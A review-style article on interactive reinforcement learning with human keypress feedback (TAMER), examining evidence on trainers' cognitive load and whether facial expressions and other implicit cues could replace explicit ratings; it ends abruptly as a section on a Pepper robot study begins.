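# The workload of rating an agent by hand, and whether facial expressions and other implicit cues can replace it

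## Training an agent by pressing keys

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring good results. The agent may steer a robot, move a video game character or place the falling pieces in Tetris. At each time step, it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A reward is a number that scores what the agent has just done. Usually a programmer writes a reward function in advance, and the agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

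Interactive reinforcement learning replaces that function with a person, called the trainer, who watches the agent and gives feedback, most often by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Researchers who build such systems often say that pressing keys tires and distracts the trainer, and that a machine could read the trainer's face, gaze or brain activity instead. Either claim could be true without the other, and both depend on what happens between a key press and the agent's next action.

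### Why a person supplies the reward

One reason to have a person train an agent is that trials cost money and sometimes kill people. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, point out that a robotic car cannot make a thousand attempts at learning to drive on mountain roads. A person who already knows good driving from bad can guide the agent away from most bad attempts early on.

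Another reason for using human feedback is that for some tasks nobody can write down the reward. *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) uses a simulated task modelled on a prosthetic arm, where the agent has to choose a grip for each object. The right grip is whichever one the user wants, and that may change from one grasp to the next, so a fixed formula could not reliably reward the right one.

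Giving feedback is also easier than demonstrating a task, because the trainer only has to judge the agent's performance and doesn't need to be able to do the task. Many people can see that a helicopter is flying badly but could not fly it themselves.

A trainer also reduces the technical problem of credit assignment, which is deciding which earlier action or event a piece of feedback refers to. In checkers, the natural reward comes at the end of the game, and the agent must work out which of its many moves earned it. A trainer can mark a move down as soon as she sees where it leads. The designers of these systems assume that her feedback already takes long-term consequences into account.

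### TAMER, step by step

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a method on that assumption called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Several later experiments with facial expressions start from it. A TAMER agent has no programmed reward. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action *a* in state *s*, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, which adds up expected future reward, it does not add up expected future feedback.

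In the simplest version the prediction is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{H}(s,a) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\phi}(s,a)$$

Here **φ** is a list of features, which are numbers that describe the state and the action, such as the height of the tallest column in Tetris. **w** holds one weight for each feature, and the agent learns by changing these weights.

When the trainer presses a key, the program has to decide which action the press was about. In Knox and Stone's version of Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so a press could only sensibly refer to the piece that had just landed. In their other test, Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to reach the top. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had taken several more actions by the time the trainer had seen one, judged it and pressed a key.

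Knox and Stone handle this by treating the trainer's delay as a random quantity with a probability density *f*(*x*), where *x* is the number of seconds between the event and the press. If action *i* began *t<sub>i</sub>* seconds before the press and ended *t*<sub>*i*−1</sub> seconds before it, its credit is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

The credit is the probability that the trainer meant this action and no other. The credits of all the recent actions sum to 1.

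The shape of *f* comes from William Hockley's psychology experiments, which timed how long people take to search a display and press a button. His timings rise steeply to a peak and trail off slowly, and a gamma distribution fits them roughly. Knox and Stone give no credit to anything less than 0.2 seconds old, since nobody reacts that fast. For Mountain Car they used a cruder curve, flat between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a press arrives just as a 150-millisecond action ends, that action gets a credit of 0, and the three before it, from latest to earliest, get 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375.

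The formula assumes that each press is about one past action. Knox and Stone concede that this will sometimes be wrong but expect little harm, because the credit is spread out anyway. Feedback meant to encourage a future action looks like a more serious source of error. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in a virtual kitchen, where trainers could reward particular objects. When the agent faced an empty bowl or tray that it had never handled, 15 of 18 trainers rewarded the object, apparently to encourage what they thought the agent was about to do. A delay curve credits only past actions, so it would apply that reward to whatever the agent had done before.

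With the credits in hand, the program updates the model. In the version that Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe, each recent action receives its own label *h*, the share of the press (or presses) that falls to it. The program compares the label with the prediction and shifts the weights by a fraction of the difference:

$$\delta = h - \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\phi}(s,a), \qquad \mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\,\delta\,\boldsymbol{\phi}(s,a)$$

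The error is δ, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one press can move the model.

Suppose the trainer presses the approval key once, worth +1, and the last three actions get credits of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, starting with the latest. Because the press is worth +1, these credits are also the actions' labels. If the latest action had a single active feature, with value 1 and weight 0.1, the model predicted 0.1 for it. The error is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04, to 0.14. The other two actions get smaller corrections in the same way.

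Knox and Stone's original algorithm instead blends the features of the recent actions in proportion to their credits, then makes one correction towards the full value of the press. If each of the three actions has its own feature with a weight of 0.1, the blend also predicts 0.1, but the error is now 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. After one press, the weight for the latest action rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, which is only trivially different from the increase under the other method.

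One press changes a weight only slightly, but a small change can be enough because the agent takes whichever action has the highest prediction, so only the order of the predictions matters. The agent can also try new actions without any built-in randomness. If the trainer keeps disapproving of a bad action, the prediction for that action falls below the prediction for another, and the agent switches. If the trainer presses nothing, the program doesn't change the model, because Knox and Stone reason that a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have left satisfied.

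The method works, at least for getting an agent started. Nine people trained Tetris agents, and after two practice runs their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. In Knox and Stone's comparison, a genetic algorithm had learned nothing by game 500, but after 3,000 games it was clearing more than half a million lines. Any replacement for the keyboard needs to help agents learn about as quickly in the first few games.

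### What the trainer does, and what the number means

The trainer chooses a key, and the program assigns the number. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual convention, in which each press counts as +1 or −1 and presses add up, so a trainer who feels strongly can press several times. In the grip task of Veeriah and colleagues, the only button was for disapproval, and each press counted as −5, five times the usual penalty. Trainers don't have to decide whether a move deserves 0.6 or 0.7, which would probably be harder.

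The same rating can also mean different things at different times. Knox and colleagues conjecture that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, as animal trainers do, so a move that was praised in the first game gets no praise in the third. They had not tested this, but they recommend learning methods that can adapt to changing standards.

From the trainer's chair, the job consists of several things at once:

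- watching the agent, which usually doesn't wait;
- keeping the goal in mind, along with the standard the agent has reached so far;
- judging what it just did against that goal, including where the action is likely to lead;
- choosing a key, or deciding not to press;
- pressing soon enough that the press lands on the right action.

All of this uses limited working memory and attention, a demand psychologists call cognitive load. The load must depend a good deal on the task, since a Tetris trainer has a pause between pieces and a Mountain Car trainer has none. Replacing the keyboard with a camera would remove the last two items on the list. It would not obviously remove the first three, because a trainer's face can show a judgment of the agent only if the trainer has watched the agent and formed one.

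### Explicit feedback and implicit cues

Explicit evaluative feedback is a deliberate judgement of an agent's behaviour, such as a keypress that counts as +1 or −1. An implicit cue is a reaction that the person did not produce in order to teach, such as a smile, a frown, a glance or a brain response. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a similar definition in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, counting facial expressions, tone of voice and head and hand movements that the person does not intend as explicit communication. Some implicit cues are not visible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Human Feedback* describes people who silently watch an agent play while electrodes on their scalps record their brain responses.

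Explicit feedback differs from implicit feedback in that the trainer intends it, whichever part of the body she uses. A trainer who smiles because the experimenter told her that smiles will train the agent is giving explicit feedback with her face. Papers on "learning from facial expressions" cover both kinds, which makes the distinction easy to miss. Veeriah and colleagues asked their one well-trained user to pose simple, repeatable expressions of pleasure or displeasure, and to be as expressive as possible. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues likewise told some of the museum visitors in their experiment that happy and sad faces would count as feedback. A spontaneous expression is made without any intention to communicate with the agent, so results for deliberate expressions don't automatically apply to it.

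Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, use "implicit feedback" in an unrelated sense, to mean the trainer's silence. They object to treating feedback as a quantity and instead treat it as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits. In 125 of 227 online training sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones. In 93 the trainer usually responded to both, in 6 the trainer mostly punished errors and ignored successes, and in 3 the trainer rarely gave feedback of either kind.

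A trainer of the most common type might stay silent after 10 per cent of correct actions and 90 per cent of wrong ones. If she makes no mistakes in judging, her silence is nine times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one, so an agent that accounts for her habits can learn from it. TAMER ignores this information. Such silence may be useful, but it is not an implicit cue in the sense defined above, because the trainer is still teaching by keypress.

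### The claim that cues can replace keypresses

Veeriah and colleagues write that giving feedback on purpose "imposes a cognitive load on the user" and takes a lot of effort. Cui and colleagues write that an agent could use implicit feedback to improve "at no cost to the human". Together, these statements make a claim with at least five parts, all of which must be true for implicit feedback to replace the keyboard.

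1. *Explicit rating costs the trainer enough to matter.* Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues write that people may tire of pressing buttons as training goes on. But researchers in the same field have also recommended keypresses for being light work. Knox and colleagues held that the load of giving positive and negative evaluations is "arguably less" than that of steering the agent by remote control. Both can be right, since one can be cheaper than remote control and still tiring. Either way the premise needs a measurement and something to compare it with.

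2. *People emit the cues without effort.* The examples that Cui and colleagues give are familiar ones, such as scowling at a robot vacuum cleaner that isn't learning anything from the scowl. The premise holds for reactions of that kind. It is doubtful for a trainer who has to remember to keep her face expressive for a quarter of an hour.

3. *The cues carry enough information about the agent's behaviour.* A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. If people smile at failures as readily as at successes, no amount of engineering will recover a verdict from the smile alone.

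4. *A machine can decode the cues and find their target.* Some facial movements last less than half a second. Reactions come after a variable delay, or before the event when the person sees it coming, and the person may be reacting to something else in the room. A keypress poses the problem of delay as well, but the program at least knows that a press occurred and which key it was.

5. *An agent that learns from the decoded cues performs well enough.* A decoder can beat chance and still rank the agent's actions wrongly, and a TAMER agent acts on the ranking. How good is good enough depends on how much the cues are supposed to replace. Veeriah and colleagues set out to reduce the number of button presses, not to abolish them, and Cui and colleagues present implicit feedback as a complement to explicit teaching, which they expect to be the more informative of the two over the same stretch of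 time. To do away with the keyboard altogether, the agent would have to come close to what the same trainer could have achieved with two keys.

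## What cognitive load is, and what a fall in keypresses shows

The usual evidence that rating an agent is mentally demanding is a count of the trainer's keypresses, which doesn't measure mental effort directly. Trainers press keys often when training starts and seldom later on. This drop could mean that they get tired, but it could also have several other causes, some of them unrelated to cognitive load.

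### Load and the things people confuse with it

The educational psychologist John Sweller developed the idea of cognitive load in the 1980s to explain why some lessons overwhelm students. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) starts from the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Working memory can handle only a few new pieces of information at a time and soon loses them. Cognitive load rises with the number of pieces a person has to consider together.

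What counts as one piece depends on what the person already knows. Sweller and colleagues give the example of the written word "characteristics", which a fluent reader takes in as a single item but a beginner has to assemble from squiggles. In Tetris, a practised player probably sees a deep gap on the left where a newcomer sees several dozen filled squares.

Sweller and colleagues divide load into two kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, given what the person already knows. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented and what the procedure makes the person do. For a trainer, judging whether the agent placed a piece well is intrinsic load, while remembering which key means approval is extraneous load. A camera could reduce only the extraneous load.

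Intrinsic load also falls as people gain expertise, so a trainer should find the judging easier in her third game than in her first. If load alone limited her keypresses, she would press more as training went on. But the theory is about students learning from lessons, which is somewhat different from a trainer watching an agent.

When researchers say that rating "tires and distracts" people, they may have any of the following in mind, and none of them is the same as load:

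- Fatigue builds up over time. After forty minutes a trainer misses a bad placement that she would have caught in the first five, although the game is no harder.
- Boredom often comes from having too little to do. The agent clears line after line, and the trainer starts thinking about lunch.
- Frustration is a feeling about how things are going. The trainer has punished the same mistake twenty times, and the agent makes it again.
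- Physical effort is work for the muscles. A trainer who presses a key four times to show strong approval may end up with a sore finger, but the pressing takes almost no thought.
- Distraction means that attention goes somewhere else. The trainer looks down to find the right key and misses the next placement.

They do overlap. Sweller and colleagues, for instance, count needless distractions among the things that raise load. But the remedies are different. With a camera, the trainer wouldn't have to press keys or glance at the keyboard, but it wouldn't help a trainer who is bored or whose agent isn't learning.

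### Three ways to measure load

A secondary-task measure estimates load from how slowly a person responds in a simple second task done alongside the main one. Suppose a trainer has to step on a pedal whenever she hears a tone. She takes 350 milliseconds while she only watches the agent and 450 while she also rates it. The extra 100 milliseconds are a rough estimate of the load that rating adds to watching.

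This method measures load as it occurs, without asking people to judge their own mental state, but the result depends on the choice of second task. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resource, so a driver copes better with spoken directions than with written ones. If the trainer had to respond to the tone with the same hand that presses the rating keys, using the keyboard would seem more demanding than it is.

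In 1992, the psychologist Fred Paas introduced a much simpler measure, a single question that asks people to rate the mental effort they invested in a task on a nine-point scale. *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* gives the end points as 1 for "very, very low" effort and 9 for "very, very high". Effort here means the capacity a person actually devotes to the task, so a trainer who has given up on a demanding task can truthfully report a low number.

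Sweller and colleagues, one of whom is Paas, argue that the scale detects small differences and is as valid and reliable as physiological measures. They accept that it measures only total load and can't separate intrinsic from extraneous load. An experimenter can address this by having people train the same agent with and without the keyboard, since the intrinsic load should then be about equal. A single rating at the end is higher than the average of ratings taken after each task, possibly because working memory is depleted by then. A study that asked trainers only once, after a long session, could therefore overstate the load.

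The third measure, the NASA Task Load Index, consists of six ratings. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed it for pilots, and it is now the standard questionnaire in research on how people use computers. The table paraphrases the questions in NASA (1986) and adds examples from training an agent.

| Scale | What the person rates | What could raise a trainer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task took | Working out where a placement will lead |
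| Physical demand | How much bodily effort it took | Pressing a key several times for each piece |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt | An agent that acts several times a second |
| Performance | How well she did, from perfect to failure | An agent that still plays badly |
| Effort | How hard she had to work | Keeping her eyes on the screen for the whole session |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt | An agent that repeats a punished mistake |

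In the simplest version, the score is the average of the six ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 100. It therefore combines things that the list above separates. If two trainers' answers differ only in their frustration ratings, 20 and 80, their scores differ by 10 points. A lower score for a camera than for a keyboard might mean less load, or it might mean that the people with the camera happened to get better agents.

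Babaei and colleagues doubt that the index can detect even large differences in computer tasks. They had 98 people type sentences with a single key while a highlight moved across groups of letters. The highlight moved every second for one group and every half second for the other. The faster version was clearly harder, since people needed 11.81 highlight steps per character, against 5.64 in the slower one. Yet the average score was 48 for the hard version and 52 for the easy one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.19). The scores also correlated at only 0.23 with those from a second workload questionnaire, which did not distinguish the versions any better.

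The experiment was a hard test for the index, because each person typed at only one speed and had nothing to compare it with. Trainers who tried both a keyboard and a camera would probably give more informative ratings. The index also passed two of Babaei and colleagues' tests. Its six answers were reasonably consistent with one another, and people gave similar scores when they repeated the task. It seems to measure something, but it isn't clear that it measures load. Babaei and colleagues mention two earlier samples in which people only waited and still scored 12 and 14.8 out of 100. They recommend scales made to measure cognitive load, including Paas's.

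### Trainers who press less

The usual argument that rating wears people out uses none of these measures. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues support their remark about tired trainers with TAMER studies in which people gave a lot of feedback early in training and very little later. They cite an experiment by Knox and others and their own research on agents that display information to the trainer. In both, the researchers changed something about the training and recorded what happened to the feedback.

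In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had students at the University of Texas train TAMER agents to play Tetris. Keypresses added up as usual, but only to a limit of +4 or −4.

In their first experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 students that the agent was learning from them and told 30 others that they were critiquing a recording. Their main guess was that the teachers would give much less feedback once the agent was playing reasonably well, because they, unlike the critics, would then have a reason to stop. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, or in how that changed over 720 placements. Knox and colleagues calculated that, given the data, no difference was more than four times as probable as a difference.

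The researchers changed the instructions for the second experiment because students in the first had pressed keys so often that there was little room to see an increase. The original instructions told students to press a key if the agent made a good or bad move. The new ones told a different group of students to press if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent. The rate of feedback dropped, although the keys, the game and the kind of agent were the same. This is a loose comparison between separate experiments with different students. Still, the new wording is unlikely to have made students more tired, so the drop probably had another cause.

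The second experiment itself tested whether an agent could get more feedback by behaving badly when the trainer went quiet. There were 79 trainers in three groups. In the first group, with 19 trainers, the agent always made the placement it predicted the trainer would like best. In the second, with 30, the agent kept a running estimate of how often the trainer was responding, and made worse placements when the estimate fell. The program updated two numbers after every piece:

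$$a \leftarrow 0.2\,a + r, \qquad b \leftarrow 0.2\,b + 1, \qquad \text{frequency} = a/b$$

Here *r* is 1 if the trainer gave feedback on that piece and 0 if she did not. If she has responded to every piece for a while, *a* and *b* are both about 1.25 and the frequency is 1. If she then gives no feedback on one piece, *a* falls to 0.25 and the frequency drops to 0.2. So one piece without feedback was enough to make the agent choose at random among five placements, ranging from the one it rated best to the one it rated worst. The lower the frequency, the more the odds generally shifted towards the lower-rated placements.

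The third group, also with 30 trainers, was used to test whether the timing of the bad behaviour mattered. Each of these agents followed the feedback record of a trainer in the second group, so its lapses did not depend on what its own trainer did.

Across all the trainers, the misbehaving agents did not receive significantly more feedback, although accounts of this experiment tend to say they received more. The difference appeared only when Knox and colleagues dropped the trainers whose agents never learned to play, reasoning that misbehaviour means little in an agent that plays badly anyway. They also dropped the trainers matched to those and the first two stretches of training. That left 16 trainers with well-behaved agents and 10 in each of the other groups. Among these, the agents that reacted to silence got more feedback than the well-behaved ones, but the evidence was weak (p < 0.1).

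Selection could account for some of the extra feedback. Two thirds of the trainers in the misbehaving groups dropped out of the analysis, against 3 of 19 in the other group, and those who managed to train a difficult agent may have been people who press a lot anyway. The extra feedback did not produce better agents either. In the full sample, the well-behaved agents learned to play significantly better.

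If the effect is real, though, trainers who had stopped pressing keys could still press them when the agent gave them something to react to. People who have run out of mental capacity shouldn't be able to do that so readily, so the result would fit a trainer who stops because the agent is doing fine.

### Trainers who get something to look at

Li and colleagues tried a friendlier method in their study of informative behaviour, which also used Tetris. They recruited people over the internet and let them train an agent for as long as they liked over seven days. Of the 51 trainers they analysed, 16 saw only the game, 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and 19 also saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about each placement.

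The uncertainty was a simple calculation. The program compared the current situation with the three most similar ones that had already received feedback, and took a weighted sum of the distances:

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.3\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

Here *d*<sub>1</sub> is the distance to the most similar situation. A trainer could bring the bar down by giving any feedback, correct or not.

Both charts raised engagement, which Li and colleagues define by how long people train the agent and how much and how often they give feedback. The figures below are multiples of the averages in the group without a chart.

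| | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Placements watched | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Feedback given | 1.7 | 3.9 |

People with the performance chart gave 1.7 times as much feedback as people without it, but over 5.7 times as many placements, so they gave only about 30 per cent as much per placement. They could set the speed of the game, and the figures imply that they ran it about two and a half times as fast. They also stayed more than twice as long, so a researcher who looked only at presses per placement would wrongly conclude that the chart had tired them out. These ratios are rough because they compare group averages.

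A chart also gives the trainer one more thing to watch. If she were already at the limit of her attention, adding it should have reduced her feedback. Many of these trainers apparently lacked a reason to go on, which suggests that boredom, or at least a lack of motivation, partly explains the decline.

Extra feedback wasn't always useful. Agents whose trainers saw the uncertainty chart ended up clearing an average of 645 lines per game, compared with 927 for those trained without a chart and 1,242 for those trained with the performance chart. None of these differences was statistically significant, but Li and colleagues suspect that people with the uncertainty chart were pressing keys to shrink the bar and paying too little attention to the game.

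The same study shows how a group's total feedback can fall because some trainers quit, even if the rest press as often as before. Every trainer without a chart had stopped by placement 2,801, while the most persistent trainer in the study went on to about 20,000. Quitting may well be a sign of tiredness, but unpaid trainers working in their spare time have plenty of other reasons to quit.

### Why a good trainer might go quiet

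Knox and colleagues found that people gave more positive than negative feedback in every condition of both experiments. Most of a fall in keypresses could therefore come from people giving less praise, and they have good reasons to praise an agent less as it improves.

One is that people may praise an action only when it is better than what they have come to expect. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues describe a learning algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues that assumes trainers behave this way. It treats feedback as an estimate of what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

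$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

*Q* is how good the action is in that situation, and *V* is how good the agent's behaviour in that situation is on average. Suppose the right move is worth 1 and the wrong move 0. If the agent picks the right move half the time, *V* is 0.5, so *Q* − *V* is +0.5 for a right move and −0.5 for a wrong one. Once the agent picks correctly 95 per cent of the time, a right move gets only +0.05, which is hardly worth a keypress, and a wrong one gets −0.95. A trainer who gives feedback this way almost stops pressing keys as the agent improves, but she is still attentive and will object strongly to a mistake, whereas a tired trainer would let some mistakes pass.

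Loftin and colleagues found that silence can also be part of how a trainer communicates, but their results don't help much to explain a fall in keypresses. A trainer with the most common habit, rewarding correct actions and ignoring wrong ones, should press more as the agent improves. For example, a trainer who rewards 90 per cent of correct actions and responds to 10 per cent of wrong ones would respond to 34 per cent of all actions when the agent is right 30 per cent of the time, and to 82 per cent when it is right 90 per cent of the time. A trainer who punished wrong actions and ignored correct ones would press less as the agent improved, but this habit was rare in their sessions.

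These explanations lead to different expectations in situations that an experimenter could set up:

| Why the trainer goes quiet | A good agent starts making mistakes | She takes a break and the agent stays the same | The agent keeps making the same passable move |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is tired | Presses come late or not at all | Presses recover | Presses fade |
| She is bored | Presses return | Presses may recover briefly | Presses fade |
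| The agent is already good | Presses return | No change | Presses continue |
| She praises only improvement | Criticism returns at once | No change | Presses fade |
| Her silence means "wrong" | Presses fall further | No change | Depends on whether she counts the move as correct |

Such a study would need an agent whose behaviour the researchers control, because the performance of an agent that learns depends on the feedback it gets. The first experiment by Knox and colleagues suggests that a recording would be enough, since people who thought they were critiquing a recording gave feedback about as often as people who thought they were teaching an agent.

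The researchers could then stop the game at random moments when the trainer had pressed nothing, and ask her whether the last move was good. If she answers quickly and correctly, she was watching and chose not to press a key, but if she can't answer, she had stopped following the game. A tone and a pedal would give a running measure of load, and asking Paas's question every few minutes would give a second one. A comparison group that watched the same recording without rating it would show how much of the load comes from the rating.

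Without a study of this kind, the fall in keypresses is weak evidence that rating takes enough effort to matter. Trainers might press fewer keys because they are tired, because the task is dull, because the agent no longer needs correcting, or because they have left. The effect of the charts supports boredom, and the results with misbehaving agents weakly support satisfaction with a good agent. Neither experiment gives specific evidence of tiredness.

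Tiredness could also explain a fall in keypresses. Babaei and colleagues note that people often keep up their performance on a demanding task by working harder, which puts some strain on them, so a rater's load could rise even if the keypresses stay steady.

Whatever its cause, the decline is a practical problem because the agent may stop receiving feedback it needs. Whether a camera would help depends on the cause. If the trainer is still following the game but finds the keys a nuisance, her face may still show her reactions after she stops pressing them. If she is bored, her face may show only boredom, and if she has left, the camera has no expressions to record.

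## Measured workload in different ways of teaching

Some researchers have measured how demanding teaching is instead of inferring it from keypresses. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons used a second task and Paas's nine-point question to compare four kinds of input that a machine could learn from in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021). They analysed the answers of 144 online workers. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft upright between two flags, and the other half on captions for photographs. Everyone tried all four kinds of input, in varying order, and answered five questions with each.

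| Kind of input | Name in the paper | Spacecraft task | Caption task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating | Showing | Steer the craft with the keyboard | Type a one-word caption |
| Thumbs | Categorizing | Give a video of one attempt a thumbs up or down | Give a suggested caption a thumbs up or down |
| Choosing | Sorting | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking | Evaluating | Select the best part of a video with a slider | Select the parts of the photograph that best justify a caption |

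Koppol and colleagues' main result is that "Evaluating", by which they mean marking the best part of a video, is the most demanding and least usable kind of input. The evaluative feedback that a TAMER trainer gives by pressing a key to approve or disapprove corresponds instead to their "Categorizing", which they list among the least demanding.

They expected load to rise with the number of answers a person could give. For a video of *T* time steps, they count 2 possible answers for thumbs and 2 for choosing. Marking allows 2<sup>*T*</sup>, because each step can be in or out of the selection, and demonstrating with four controls allows 4<sup>*T*</sup>. With ten steps, that makes 1,024 ways to mark a video and 1,048,576 ways to steer. (The slider in the experiment selected only one continuous stretch, so ten steps would really allow 55 selections.)

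### What the two measures showed

While people worked on each question, a circle on the screen kept changing colour, and they had to press a key whenever it turned pink. After each kind of input, they rated their mental effort and frustration.

| Measure | Spacecraft task | Caption task |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the circle | Slower when demonstrating than with thumbs (p < 0.05) | Faster when marking than with any other input (p < 0.01) |
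| Rated mental effort | Marking highest (p < 0.001), choosing above thumbs (p < 0.006) | Marking highest (p < 0.001) |
| Time to answer | Marking longest, choosing longer than thumbs or demonstrating (p < 0.01) | Marking longest (p < 0.01) |
| Confidence in each answer | Thumbs and demonstrating above choosing and marking (p < 0.01) | Demonstrating highest, then thumbs, above choosing and marking (p < 0.01) |
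| Frustration | Marking highest | Marking highest |
| Order of preference | Demonstrating, choosing, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, choosing, demonstrating, marking |

The kind of input significantly affected reaction times in both tasks (F(3, 213) = 6.57 for the spacecraft and 20.04 for the captions, p < 0.001 for each). These figures imply that it accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation within people in the caption task, but a modest 8 per cent or so in the spacecraft task, which is more like training an agent.

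The two measures of load gave conflicting results for marking. People rated it the hardest in both tasks, but in the caption task they reacted to the circle faster while marking than at any other time. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people had more chances to respond to the circle because marking took so long. Another reason might be that people who were steering or typing were already using the keyboard when the circle turned pink, but that wouldn't explain why people also reacted more slowly when giving a thumbs up or down to a caption.

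In the spacecraft task, people reacted to the circle faster when rating with thumbs than when steering. This fits Knox and colleagues' guess that rating an agent is less demanding than controlling it remotely. Effort ratings did not clearly differ between thumbs and steering, but they were lower for thumbs than for choosing and marking. Demonstrating was also among the easiest kinds of input, despite its million possible answers. Koppol and colleagues suspect that people who steer a craft don't consider every possible path.

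People don't necessarily like a kind of input because it is easy. In the spacecraft task, they ranked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings third, behind steering the craft and choosing between videos. Perhaps flying a spacecraft is more fun than rating a landing. A trainer could then tire of rating because it is dull, even if it takes little thought.

The experiment also has two gaps that matter for the claim about keypresses. Nobody watched the videos without rating them, so the results rank the four kinds of input by load but don't show how much load the rating itself adds. Five questions per kind of input are also far too few to tire most people out.

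### Rating a finished video and rating a live agent

Rating a finished video is probably easier than rating an agent as it acts. The rater can see how the attempt ended before she answers, and she doesn't miss anything while she decides. She rates the whole video, so she doesn't have to press a key within a fraction of a second of a particular action. In the spacecraft task, the answer was also often obvious, because the researchers had made equal numbers of successful and failed landings. The craft didn't learn between videos, so people had no reason to raise their standards.

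One advantage of live rating is that the trainer can let an action pass without comment, whereas the online workers had to answer every question. The difference also depends on the agent's speed. Rating Tetris placements is almost like rating a series of short videos, unlike rating Mountain Car.

Time pressure can make feedback less accurate. In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning* (Tegen, Davidsson and Persson, 2023), 18 volunteers labelled photographs as cats or dogs while a program learned from the labels. They had four seconds each time, but the number of photographs on the screen rose from one to three, six and finally nine, which left 0.44 seconds for each. Once the program had learned a little, it preselected labels and treated them as correct unless the volunteer changed them. The labels became less accurate as the number of photographs increased.

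Tegen and colleagues attribute this to a higher cognitive workload, but they did not measure workload. With nine photographs, a person may know every answer and still not have time to move the mouse to all the wrong labels. Similarly, if a trainer missed a fast agent's bad action, it would be unclear whether she was overloaded or moved her finger too slowly.

### Judging the last action or suggesting the next one

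*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) studied live keypresses. Ten students judged each action a Mountain Car agent had just taken by pressing one key to agree or another to disagree. Ten others used two keys to tell it whether to accelerate left or right next. Everyone had half a second per step to respond and could make the game somewhat faster or slower. The researchers had explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand.

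The students who gave suggestions responded to more than twice as many steps as those who gave judgements (p = 0.037), and to almost twice the share of steps (p = 0.11). Their responses were also about twice as accurate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Bignold and colleagues counted any p-value up to 0.1146 as significant, citing their small number of participants. This threshold equals the p-value of the weakest difference they claim. Only the differences in number of responses and accuracy would pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

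Bignold and colleagues' explanation for the gap in accuracy between judging and suggesting is that people press late. Judging may well also be harder, since a student who judges has to notice which action the agent took and compare it with the right one, while a student who suggests can simply accelerate in the direction the car is already moving.

Suppose the car is rolling to the right, so accelerating right is correct. If a student suggests "right" one step late, the suggestion is usually still correct because the car is still rolling to the right. But if a student sees the car accelerate left and disagrees one step late, the student may punish the correct action, because an untrained agent often does something different at the next step.

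This delay could produce a gap of about the observed size on its own. The agent had three actions, of which one was correct at most steps, and about two thirds of the judgements were approvals. If the agent chose at random, a student whose judgement was perfect but always one step late would be correct about this often:

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}=\frac{4}{9}\approx 44\%$$

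The first term covers approvals assigned to a correct action, and the second covers disapprovals assigned to a wrong one. Late suggestions would nearly always be correct, so much of the inaccuracy may come from how the program assigned each press to an action. TAMER's credit formula was designed to reduce this kind of error.

The students did not rate their mental effort or respond to a second task. Bignold and colleagues asked them whether they had spent too much time with the agent, and most people in both groups were content with the time spent. The students gave feedback on only about nine steps on average, so the experiment could hardly have tired them. Each session ended when the student either thought the agent had learned the task or no longer wanted to give advice, so its length doesn't indicate tiredness.

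### Stars, pairs and the load index

The experiment in *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2022) included a questionnaire on workload. Thirty people taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. One group rated each attempt from one to five stars, and the other saw two attempts at a time and picked the better one. The robot waited after each attempt, so the trainers were under little time pressure.

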